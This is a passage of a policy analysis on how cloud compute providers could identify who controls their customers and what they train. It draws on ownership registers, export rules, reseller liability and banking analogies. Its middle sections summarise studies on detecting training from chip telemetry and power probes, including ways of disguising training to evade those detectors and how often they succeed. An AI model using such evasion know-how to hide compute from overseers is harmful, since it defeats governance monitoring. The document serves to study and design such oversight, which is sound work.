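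The new checks should get rid of false names such as Mr XXXXXX. They are less useful against a nominee with a valid passport, because they confirm his identity but not whether he really owns the company. A provider can still search a public register, unlike a closed one, and notice if the same person is listed as the owner of 300 companies.

In 2018 the EU told its members to open their company ownership registers to the public. A Luxembourg company and its owner objected, and on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access because it interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost at once. A 2024 directive requires members to give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners who investigate money laundering. Members were given until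 July 2026 to put those provisions into national law.

The directive also gives access to a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid any link to money laundering or terrorist financing. A compute provider might qualify, but its claim is weaker if its real purpose is to comply with an American export rule or to find out who is training a very large model.

Fjordline, the hypothetical Norwegian operator, could not use any of these registers to find out who owns Meridian itself. Singapore has a central register of the people who control companies, but only public agencies can see it. Fjordline would have to ask Meridian who owns it.

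### The question American banks ask

American banks are in much the same position. FinCEN adopted the Customer Due Diligence Rule in 2016, and banks have had to follow it since May 2018. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it (at most four people) and one person with significant responsibility for running it.

The bank then has to verify these people's identities, but it can accept the customer's word that they own the company unless it knows of a reason to doubt it.

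Suppose Meridian opens an account under this rule. The man in Shenzhen owns 24 percent, so Meridian doesn't have to list him as an owner. Meridian names its hired chief executive as the person in charge, and the bank checks her passport. Everyone has complied with the rule, but the bank's file does not mention the man who controls the company.

WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) sets out the changes to the rule that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026. The proposal would make permanent an exemption that FinCEN has already granted, so that banks don't have to collect the same ownership details every time an existing customer opens another account. It also confirms that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer number,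 which the government issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a substitute. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The banking regulator FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal, and its chairman said greater flexibility would let banks concentrate on the biggest threats. WilmerHale sees "little value" in collecting the same information repeatedly, and calls the immigration changes more politically controversial. The three changes would not help a bank discover that a customer had named the wrong owner, nor would they change how the rules treat a 24 percent stake.

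The relief from repeat checks is also a poor model for computing. A bakery that opens a savings account probably has the same owners as last year, but an AI start-up may sell new investors a 20% stake just before it rents more chips with their money. The repeat assessments in California's SB 1047 would have suited such a start-up better.

### Parents, headquarters and the 50 percent rule

The chip rules are based on the company at the top of the ownership chain rather than a person, so they cover different customers than a rule based on individual owners would. If a large Shenzhen company's shares are spread among thousands of investors and no individual owns 25 percent, a bank might record no owner beyond the chief executive. The chip rules would still cover the company because its headquarters are in China.

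Now suppose the man in Shenzhen sells his Chinese company and holds Meridian's shares directly. A beneficial-owner check would find him at once. But Meridian would no longer have a parent company, and its headquarters is in Singapore, so on a plain reading it would no longer count as a restricted-country company. The remote access rule's separate duty to look for any Chinese ownership or control should still reveal him, though it is unclear what the operator must do next. Questions about who really owns a cloud company, such as those about Singapore's Megaspeed, can therefore matter much more under one test than under another.

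The parent test also sets no percentage for partial ownership. BIS's May 2026 guidance applies it to any company with an "ultimate parent" in China or another listed country. It would be a matter of judgement whether the Shenzhen company, which owns 24 percent of Meridian and controls 40 percent of the votes, is its parent. This makes the test harder to evade than a 25 percent threshold, because an owner can't simply keep a stake just below the limit. It also leaves an honest operator unsure whether it needs a licence.

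BIS tried a precise ownership percentage in a different rule. Its affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List to companies they own. It did the same for companies owned by parties on a military list or by some parties under Treasury sanctions. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule covers any company in which such owners hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or combined.

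Under this rule, a company that is at least half-owned by a listed company becomes restricted itself, and its stakes in other companies then count in full rather than being multiplied as in the bank example. If the Shenzhen company were on the Entity List, its 60 percent stake in the Dubai firm would make that firm restricted, and the firm's whole 40 percent stake in Meridian would count. Meridian would still be below the 50 percent threshold. But if a second listed company held another 10 percent of Meridian, the two stakes together would bring it under the rule, even if their owners had no connection to each other.

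Under the BIS rule, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but can't work out the size of the stake must get a licence before going ahead, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. A customer therefore gains nothing by being vague about the percentage. Under the bank rule, by contrast, a customer with confusing papers and a plausible signature may well get its account.

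The affiliates rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after the agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. While the rule is suspended, as Arnold & Porter explain, the Entity List restrictions apply only to the companies it names and to parts of them, such as branches, that are not legally separate. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the restrictions won't apply to the subsidiary unless it is listed too.

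The gap is smaller than it looks for advanced chips, because a listed Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad already need a licence based on where their parent is headquartered. The affiliates rule would make the most difference for listed companies based elsewhere, and for joint ventures in which several listed companies have large stakes but none is clearly the parent.

### What a compute provider could do better

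A bank that opens thousands of company accounts a week needs a form that a clerk can process in minutes, and the percentage threshold and signed declaration suit that purpose. A compute provider with a dozen very large customers does not need the form, because it can investigate each one.

Even a customer renting just enough H100s to reach the remote access rule's threshold would pay about $33 million a year, at the hourly price of $5 per H100 that Heim and Egan assumed. Prices have changed since 2023, but a contract of this size would clearly cover a few weeks of work by a lawyer and an investigator.

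The provider could start by dropping the 25 percent threshold and asking for the full shareholder list of every company in the chain, along with the agreements that set out who appoints the directors and who can veto their decisions. In Meridian's case, those papers would show the Dubai firm's 40 percent and the Shenzhen company's majority stake behind it, so the provider would see the owner that the arithmetic hid from the bank. It might still disregard a pension fund with 2 percent, but only after seeing the list.

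A provider should also ask where the customer's money comes from. Few customers can pay for a very large training run out of their own earnings, so most rely on a lender, investor or guarantor, who usually wants some say over the customer in return. The provider has an ordinary commercial reason to ask for the financing documents, because it needs to know whether the customer can pay. Unlike a bank, it can't see the customer's other payments, but it can partly make up for this by asking for bank records and audited accounts before it builds the cluster.

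Provider and customer then work together for months. The provider's engineers learn who decides on the layout of the cluster, who can approve a change to the contract, and who complains when a rack fails. If Meridian's chief executive has to wait for an answer from Shenzhen before agreeing to anything, the sales team will probably notice. A bank clerk doesn't see who runs a company this closely. But someone has to tell the sales team that such signs matter and give them a person to report them to, preferably one whose bonus doesn't depend on the deal.

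The contract can require Meridian to report any change in its owners, lenders or directors within a few days, and let Fjordline suspend service if it doesn't. Fjordline can also follow the approach of the suspended affiliates rule and treat an owner it can't identify as a reason to refuse the customer. This is perhaps the biggest improvement on bank practice. An investigator may never be able to identify the people behind a trust in a secretive jurisdiction, but she doesn't have to if the customer gets no chips until it explains who they are. Some legitimate investors will dislike this, and a provider that is short of customers will be tempted to make exceptions for them.

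A patient owner with a loyal nominee could still pass these checks. If the nominee has real money in his account, a believable career and a secret agreement with the owner, Fjordline's investigator will find only a wealthy man who owns a robotics company. A government might know more from intercepted messages or another country's tax files, so providers would need an official they can ask about a name before signing a contract. Fjordline should also get the nominee's signed statement that he holds the shares for nobody else. He could lie, but if the secret agreement is discovered, Fjordline can cut off the company's access to the chips the same day, and prosecutors can start from the signed statement.

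## Can a provider tell what a customer is training?

Even if Fjordline establishes who controls Meridian, it has only Meridian's word for what the 1,000 chips will be doing. Providers don't normally read their customers' code and data, and Heim and colleagues think they should do so only to keep a cluster running or when the law compels it. Otherwise, a provider has to learn about the work from invoices, power meters, network switches and the counters built into the chips. The six providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 often collected such readings already, to find out how customers used their machines and to improve the service.

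### Estimating the size of a run

The total arithmetic a customer could have done follows from four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the work actually achieves. Take 760 H100s, roughly the most that an operator can supply to a restricted-country company without a licence. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, they do

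760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s, at 40 percent utilisation | Total in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 385 days | 10.5 years |
| 50,000, as rented by Larkspur | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 days | 59 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days |

Utilisation is the only number a provider can't get from its own contract and invoices. The "GPU utilization" figure in Nvidia's software is the share of time a chip was doing any work, and a busy chip may be working at a third of its top speed. Other counters on the chip give a closer measure of how much arithmetic it did. Power draw is a rough guide, but Heim and colleagues warn that it does not rise in proportion to the work and that each type of chip needs its own calibration.

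A provider that has measured nothing can still calculate an upper limit on the computation a customer used by assuming 100 percent utilisation. For the 760 chips over 90 days, the limit is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so they cannot have reached the EU threshold in that format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which raises the limit to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. No real training run gets near 100 percent utilisation, so the provider could fairly safely leave this customer alone, but the limit depends heavily on the number format, which isn't on the invoice.

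The estimate also covers everything the customer did with the chips, so it is an upper limit on the largest single training run. The customer may have used the same amount of computing power to train a dozen small models or to answer users' requests.

### One large run or a dozen small ones

Larkspur told its provider that it would train a dozen small models on its 50,000 chips. The provider can largely tell whether it did from the volume and timing of traffic at the network switches, without reading any of that traffic. In a typical large run, groups of chips each process a different batch of data, then combine the resulting changes to the model before starting the next step. This sends regular pulses of traffic through the whole cluster. Training a dozen separate models would instead produce traffic within a dozen sets of chips and almost none between them.

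Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to keep their chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the outside world. When a model is serving users, requests come in from the internet and answers go back out, and this traffic usually rises and falls over the day.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns these signs into a simple test. If the customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider checks the job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines against a limit for each. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two counts as "potentially training" and is examined more closely, and a job below all three is considered too small to matter. Even a crude test like this is hard to fool, because a customer can add fake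 activity but can't remove the computation that training requires.

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, so that providers would also detect pieces of a larger run. Our 760 chips would reach that limit in 39 days. A limit this low would also cause false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept the unnecessary inspections because, they argue, only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. That is true of training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, but many more companies can afford one at 10²⁴.

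### Telling training from other work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed among its unsolved problems how to reliably sort workloads into training, inference (running a finished model, for example to answer users) and work unrelated to AI. Two teams have since made substantial progress on small numbers of chips.

Methods for detecting training rely on a physical difference between training a model and using it. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each number in the model should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chips then update those numbers. For the same amount of text, training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as answering, and the updates leave a distinct pattern in the power readings.

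Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. The runs included ordinary training, language models answering questions, weather-style scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the rest. It did almost as well on kinds of chip that were not in its training data, so a provider might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

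At a false alarm rate of about 3 percent, a provider with 1,000 jobs that are not training and ten that secretly are would get ten correct alarms and about 31 false ones, so three out of four alarms would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had already worried that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each alarm led to a report to a regulator. An alarm that is right a quarter of the time is a good enough reason to call the customer and ask, but not to cut off their service.

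Rahman and Tajdari also disguised some of the training. The classifier still detected training 95 percent of the time on average when it hadn't seen that kind of disguise before, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. A regulator would have to guard its classifier and keep retraining it.

The largest machines in the study had eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari think jobs on bigger clusters are easier to identify because the traffic between chips adds evidence, and they caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. That is encouraging, but their machines were far smaller than a 50,000-chip cluster. The team also ran all the jobs itself. Heim and colleagues criticized most of the earlier classification studies for the same reason, since real customers' software is much more varied than anything a few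 researchers set up. Large providers could fix this fairly easily by training a classifier on recordings from their own clusters, with customers' declarations as labels.

### When nobody trusts the meter

Chip counter readings are only as reliable as the software that collects them. In an ordinary cloud account, only the provider controls that software. But a developer that leases whole machines for six years may install its own operating system, and a colocation tenant owns its machines. Either could send the provider old readings from a harmless job. A provider under suspicion could deceive a regulator in the same way.

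In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of a single H200 from outside, with a current sensor clamped around its supply cable. They made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. Using 930 recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 other kinds of work, their detector separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

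They then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector with no earlier exposure to the disguise still caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a check for the mark that the rewriting step leaves raised that rate to at least 98 percent. All four disguises slowed the training, by 28 to 69 percent. If a large cluster slowed by the same proportion, hiding Larkspur's $350 million run would raise its cost to between $490 million and $1.1 billion. That would deter many developers, though some would pay it.

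Using the probe requires access to the building, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would have to monitor it on site. An inspector who can choose which chips to watch probably wouldn't need 50,000 probes, because a run that uses the whole cluster should leave traces on every chip. But nobody has shown that the method works on more than one H200.

### Getting the customer to prove it

Besides monitoring customers, a provider can require them to supply evidence as a condition of renting the chips, starting with a declaration of what they will run. A declaration is easy to fake on its own. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider collect one from anyone who rents a cluster large enough for the most advanced models and check it against the automatic classification.

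More ambitious schemes would let a developer prove something about its work without showing the work to the provider.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | What the customer says it is doing | Usable now, weak alone |
| Snapshots of the model during training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Research proposal |
| Confidential computing | That a particular program or test ran, and its result | Hardware on sale, checks on training still immature |
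| Signed meters on the chip | How much each chip computed | Design stage |
| Limits on traffic between chips | That a cluster cannot do large-scale training | Prototype |

With snapshots, the developer saves copies of its model at intervals, and an inspector later repeats a stretch of the training from one copy to see whether it leads to the next. But each copy is the model itself, which no developer will hand to a provider that is also a competitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests running such computations in a data centre that both sides have checked and that can keep their contents private.

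Confidential computing runs programs in a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can sign a statement of which program ran there. Larkspur could run an agreed safety test inside and give its provider only the score and the signed statement. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated its use for checks like this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that existing tools still cause a substantial slowdown, especially in training.

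*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a signed meter, which would count a chip's operations and sign each reading with a key built into the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari say their own classifier would need three protections, all of them in place, to be trustworthy against a hostile operator running its own machines. The monitor must read the counters by a route that the operator's software can't alter, the signature must prevent anyone from replaying old readings, and the chip must prove that nobody has swapped the monitoring program for a less strict one.

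The last approach in the table doesn't rely on detection. If a customer says it only wants to serve users, the provider can cap the bandwidth between its machines at a level that is high enough for inference but far too low for large-scale training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working prototype on AI chips. In its tests, generating images and video took less communication than training did, which eases the concern that a cap would block those uses. A cap doesn't help with a customer like Larkspur that says it is training something.

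*Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in July 2025 that governments could, with serious effort, verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. That effort includes designing special-purpose hardware and installing it in existing data centres, so a law that takes effect next year can't rely on this kind of verification.

### What a training total misses

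A provider's count of the computing power a customer uses leaves out any part of a training run placed with other providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that newer training methods make it more feasible to split runs this way, and that providers will find this hard to detect unless they share information.

Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. They think a regulator could catch training runs split across providers if the providers identified their customers and sent reports on large jobs to one place to be added up. Heim and colleagues want providers to report a customer's computing speed as well as the total computing it has used, so that a customer with enough chips to reach a threshold in two months stands out before it gets there. But Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the most advanced training, which looks doubtful now that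 a neocloud like TensorWave leases out hundreds of megawatts. They also assume that the reports identify customers correctly. If a customer can hide its owner from one provider, it can also hide the connection between its accounts at several.

The total compute used in training is also becoming a worse measure of what a model can do, even when the provider gets it exactly right. Thresholds were set when developers used most of their compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Since late 2024 they have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. SB 53 counts this work towards a model's total, but writing the attempts is inference. It can take up most of the chip time, and its power use may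 look much like that of a model answering customers.

Neither classification team lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs, so nobody knows how well their detectors would work on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Reinforcement learning runs also tend to use chips at well below the 40 percent utilisation that suits pre-training, so the formula could greatly overstate the total unless the provider measures actual utilisation.

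Developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it longer to work on each problem or running many copies together. No training threshold counts the computing used to run a model, such as the computing that hundreds of agents did during the attack on Hugging Face in July. BIS's limit on chip capacity does cover such use.

Training methods are also steadily improving. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer with 760 H100s would need ten and a half years to train it with today's methods, but could wait two years and then finish in 14 months. The developer would have to know the better methods, though, and the trend may not last.

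Al Ramiah and colleagues considered whether memory speed or the bandwidth between chips might be a better trigger than a FLOP count. They kept the FLOP count because the other measures are complicated and vary too much between systems, and would use the others only for follow-up investigations.

### Whether the model is dangerous

Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The 760 chips would reach it in about four days. A provider could measure the amount of computation well enough, but it couldn't tell whether the customer was training on DNA or ordinary text, and so whether the lower threshold applied. Heim and colleagues gave this as an example of a rule that providers couldn't check from the measurements they had.

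Confidential computing might one day let a customer prove which data it used to train a model, or how the model scored on a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Somebody would still have to choose the test and decide what score is too high, and that should be a regulator with access to the model rather than a cloud company.

The provider's records can make it harder for the developer to lie about what it trained. If Larkspur's 50,000 chips worked as one cluster for two months and Larkspur then gives the inspectors a dozen small drug-research models, the inspectors can compare the compute those models would have needed with the 10²⁶ FLOP in the provider's records, and ask Larkspur for the large model.

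## Who answers when the capacity is resold?

Resale can leave the hardware readings with one company and the customer's name with another. Suppose a financing company buys 5,000 H100s and leases them to Calder, a hypothetical American cloud company with a data centre in Norway. Calder leases 2,000 of the chips to Palmcrest, a reseller in Dubai, and Palmcrest rents 1,000 of those to Meridian, the robotics company with a hidden owner in Shenzhen. The financing company knows whether Calder has paid its rent. Calder can measure how hard the 1,000 chips are working, but knows them only as part of Palmcrest's order. Palmcrest has Meridian's papers and payments, but perhaps no hardware readings.

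### Three ways to assign the duty

A government could make Palmcrest alone responsible for identifying Meridian. It could hold every company in the chain responsible for what it knows or should know. Or it could make Calder answer for everyone below it.

| Rule | Palmcrest's duty | Calder's duty | Who answers if Palmcrest lies about Meridian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company facing the tenant | Identify Meridian and its owner | None | Palmcrest |
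| Every company with knowledge | Act on what it knows or has reason to know | The same | Palmcrest, and Calder if it ignored warning signs |
| The top provider, for everyone below it | Whatever its contract with Calder requires | Make sure someone identifies every tenant | Calder, which can try to recover its losses from Palmcrest |

Making only Palmcrest responsible takes the least work, because Palmcrest already deals with Meridian. But Meridian chooses its reseller, so it can look for the one that checks its customers least, and a determined owner can set up his own reseller. A reseller may have few assets, so a large fine wouldn't deter it much. American or Norwegian officials who wanted Palmcrest's files would also need help from the authorities in Dubai.

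The remote access rule holds companies responsible for what they know, even about indirect customers like Meridian. This is fair to a company that had no way of learning the truth, but it also lets a false assurance pass up the chain. Palmcrest can tell Calder that none of its tenants has a Chinese parent, and Calder can repeat this to the server maker. All three then have a letter on file, although only Palmcrest has dealt with Meridian. If the assurance is a competent lie, the companies relying on it will see few warning signs.

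If Calder has to answer for Palmcrest, it has a reason to choose its resellers carefully. Calder is also easier to find than Palmcrest, has more to lose and can switch off the chips. But it is hard to decide how much Calder must guarantee. If the government fines it for every forged passport that Palmcrest accepts, its safest course is to stop dealing with resellers. Palmcrest can ignore its own procedure for checking customers if Calder only has to make sure that one exists.

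### What the 2024 proposal asked of American providers

The 2024 customer-identification proposal mostly took the milder approach of making providers answer for their resellers' procedures. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that foreign resellers might not record which hackers were renting American servers through them.

Calder would have had to make Palmcrest adopt a written customer identification programme with the same minimum checks as Calder's. Every year it would have had to send the Commerce Department a description of Palmcrest's programme and a list of all its own foreign resellers. If the department asked for Palmcrest's full programme, Calder would have had ten days to produce it. If Calder received evidence that Palmcrest was not carrying out the checks, it would have had to take steps to close the account. Once it knew Palmcrest had not fixed the problem, it would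 have had 30 days to end the relationship.

Large training runs had a separate procedure. Palmcrest would have had 15 days to tell Calder about a run by a foreign customer, and Calder would have had to send the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. According to the preamble, the report needed little more than the customer's details, but the draft regulation also required the estimated number of operations and the start and end dates. A reseller without hardware readings would have had to get this information from the customer. If Palmcrest failed to report, Calder would first have asked it for evidence of compliance, then suspended its supply if the answer was unsatisfactory.

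Under the proposal, the owner of the building that houses the machines would not have had to report. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in another firm's facility, and the American company has to report. Exempting the building's owner seems right, and a financing company should be exempt too.

Continuing to deal with a reseller that had no proper programme would itself have been a violation. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At $5 an hour per chip, Palmcrest's 2,000 chips would cost it about $88 million a year, so on a one-year lease Calder would have risked a penalty of up to about $175 million.

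Even so, Calder would not have learned who Palmcrest's ordinary tenants were. The annual form covered Palmcrest's methods and the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, but not the tenants' names, which Palmcrest kept in Dubai.

Palmcrest could also have escaped Calder's supervision by setting up a company in Delaware. The proposal treated American resellers as providers with their own duty to check customers, so Calder would not have had to answer for them. That makes sense for a reseller like Microsoft, but much less sense for a newly bought shell company. If Palmcrest had leased its chips to a second reseller, it would have had to identify that reseller, but the proposal did not make clear who would have answered for the second reseller's tenants.

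The department did not know how many American resellers its rule would affect. It estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms might have new duties, and reached the higher number by adding every telecommunications reseller in the country to about 25 cloud providers. A government that wanted to supervise resellers directly would first have to find them, and asking each provider for a list is a sensible way to start.

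### How banks handle other banks' customers

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A small bank in Belize usually can't move dollars through the American payment system directly, so it opens an account at a large bank in New York and sends its customers' payments through that account. The New York bank, called a correspondent, handles money for thousands of people who aren't its customers.

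The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 requires American banks to carry out due diligence on the foreign banks that hold these accounts. The New York bank has to consider what business the Belize bank does, which markets it serves, what the account is for and how well Belize supervises its banks. It must then review the account periodically to see whether the activity matches what it was told to expect.

The Belize bank may let other banks use its New York account, an arrangement known as nesting. The law classes some foreign banks as riskier, such as those with an offshore licence. For these, the New York bank must find out whether nesting is happening and, if it is, take reasonable steps to assess the risk, which may include learning the other banks' names.

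American banks do not generally have to know their customers' customers. The Treasury and the federal banking regulators said so in a joint fact sheet in August 2016, and the Financial Action Task Force said much the same about its international standards that October. The New York bank is responsible for choosing and monitoring the Belize bank properly. Calder's position under the 2024 proposal would have been similar.

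In correspondent banking, wire transfers normally carry the names of the sender and the recipient, so the New York bank can compare each payment with a sanctions list without opening a file on either person. A job on a rented cluster arrives with no name attached, so Calder would have to get one from Palmcrest.

American officials can also demand records from any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. If the foreign bank neither complies nor challenges the demand in court, the government can notify the New York bank, which then has ten business days to close the account. Few banks can risk losing their dollar payments. A similar rule for chips would let officials ask Palmcrest for its file on Meridian and have Calder cut Palmcrest off if it refused. This may be the most useful rule to copy from banking, because Calder would not have to judge Meridian.

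### Why banks dropped whole countries

Many banks decided that foreign correspondents were not worth the trouble. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of the 20 large international banks reported a decline in their correspondent relationships, as did about half of the national banking authorities. The Caribbean seemed the worst affected region. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of Belize's nine banks still had full-service correspondent accounts.

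The trend continued after the regulators' reassurances. Writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2020, Rice, von Peter and Boar found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Banks also dropped certain types of customer. In another World Bank survey from 2015, 28 percent of money-transfer companies said they could no longer get banking services. Most of these companies stayed in business through other channels, which are probably harder for the authorities to monitor.

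Rice and co-authors found that banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money, so the withdrawals partly followed the risk. Banks also ended some relationships because they were unprofitable. But a country's average risk is a crude guide to the risk of any one bank there, so an honest bank in Belize could lose its account along with a dishonest one.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from a small foreign bank, spends $50,000 checking it and could be fined $100 million if it misses something. That leaves a profit of $150,000, so the New York bank should close the account if it thinks the chance of the fine is more than 0.15 percent a year. Better checking might lower that chance, but it would also reduce the profit.

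Calder has more reason to keep Palmcrest. If it makes a 20 percent profit on the $88 million lease, it earns about $17.5 million, a tenth of the maximum civil penalty. It would therefore walk away only if it thought the chance of that penalty was at least 10 percent, and it can afford a thorough investigation to reduce that chance. This assumes that the penalty depends on the size of the deal and that Calder has no other customer for the chips. If another customer would rent them immediately at the same price, Calder would lose almost nothing by refusing Palmcrest, and even a very small risk would be reason enough to refuse.

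### Nvidia's limits and its sellers' refusals

Chip sellers were in that position in 2026, because demand for Nvidia's best chips exceeded supply. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Nvidia more than halved the list of Asian customers it had cleared to buy AI chips and toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, it sent staff to customers' data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users. This was at least an attempt to judge companies one by one, though outsiders can't tell how many of the companies Nvidia removed were fronts for smugglers.

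By early November, Nvidia was also telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, as Stan reports in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new contracts. The company neither confirmed nor denied it at the time.

Nvidia's limit and the remote access rule, which came two weeks later, restrict different companies. A neocloud with 50,000 H100s could rent 24,500 of them to Chinese firms and stay within Nvidia's limit, although that is about 32 times the number that requires a US licence. A neocloud with 600 chips that rents 400 to a Chinese company needs no licence, but breaks Nvidia's limit. A limit on the Chinese share of a company's business may reveal whether the company exists mainly to serve Chinese customers, but it is a poor way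 to find large training runs.

After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds that they would not supply any chips if the buyer planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays this from a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The condition was stricter than the government's rule, which set a threshold and offered licences above it. The sellers' reasoning was probably the same as the banks'. A seller that supplies a neocloud with a few Chinese tenants has to track how many there are and how much they rent, and earns nothing extra for doing so.

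Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The halt is weaker evidence than its resemblance to the banks' withdrawal from the Caribbean suggests, because all four countries are among the five where the rule requires a licence for most shipments, and the halt might last only until Nvidia works out how to comply.

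A seller that refuses all Chinese tenants still has to check its customers. It has to find out that Meridian has a Chinese owner, or trust a neocloud that may itself be trusting Palmcrest. Stopping all shipments to Malaysia is much easier, because a shipping address is easier to check than an owner. That is probably one reason banks left whole countries.

At the end of November, Nvidia was reported to be asking neoclouds for a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, a second-hand account of a report in The Information. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia is trying to identify its customers' customers, which American banks don't generally have to do. But it is doing so privately, under unpublished rules, and it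 has a financial interest in some of the neoclouds. Faisal mentions potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion. A neocloud that is denied chips this way may have nobody to appeal to.

### Contracts, audits and a reseller that lies

Calder can put many of these duties into its lease. Palmcrest would promise to check tenants to Calder's standard, to name each large tenant before giving it access, and not to lease to another reseller without permission. It would also have to put the same terms into its own contracts, so that Meridian could not sublet the chips either. Lawyers call these flow-down clauses. They work well with a reseller that is honest but disorganised, because they set out what it must do and when.

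These contract terms protect Calder less if Palmcrest is lying. Palmcrest might promise to cover any fine that Calder has to pay because of Palmcrest's tenants, but if the fine is $175 million and Palmcrest has $3 million in the bank, Calder will recover $3 million at most. The right to suspend service is more valuable, because Calder can use it without winning a lawsuit or finding Palmcrest's money.

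The usefulness of audit rights depends on what the auditor examines. If Palmcrest helped Meridian hide its owner, its file on Meridian will look in order. Calder should therefore insist on speaking to large tenants directly and on seeing bank records that show who paid Palmcrest. It should also compare Palmcrest's customer list with its own readings. If Palmcrest lists twenty tenants with 50 chips each, but the network switches show 1,000 chips exchanging data as one cluster for a month, Calder should ask Palmcrest to explain the difference. This comparison is much weaker if Meridian is only answering users' requests, since small groups of chips can do that separately.

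The number of chips also limits how many tenants Calder has to investigate. Palmcrest has 2,000 H100s, so it can have at most two tenants at a time with more than 760 chips, roughly the threshold in the remote access rule. Calder could investigate both tenants itself. A New York bank can't narrow its search this way, because a foreign bank may send payments for thousands of customers and a small payment can matter as much as a large one.

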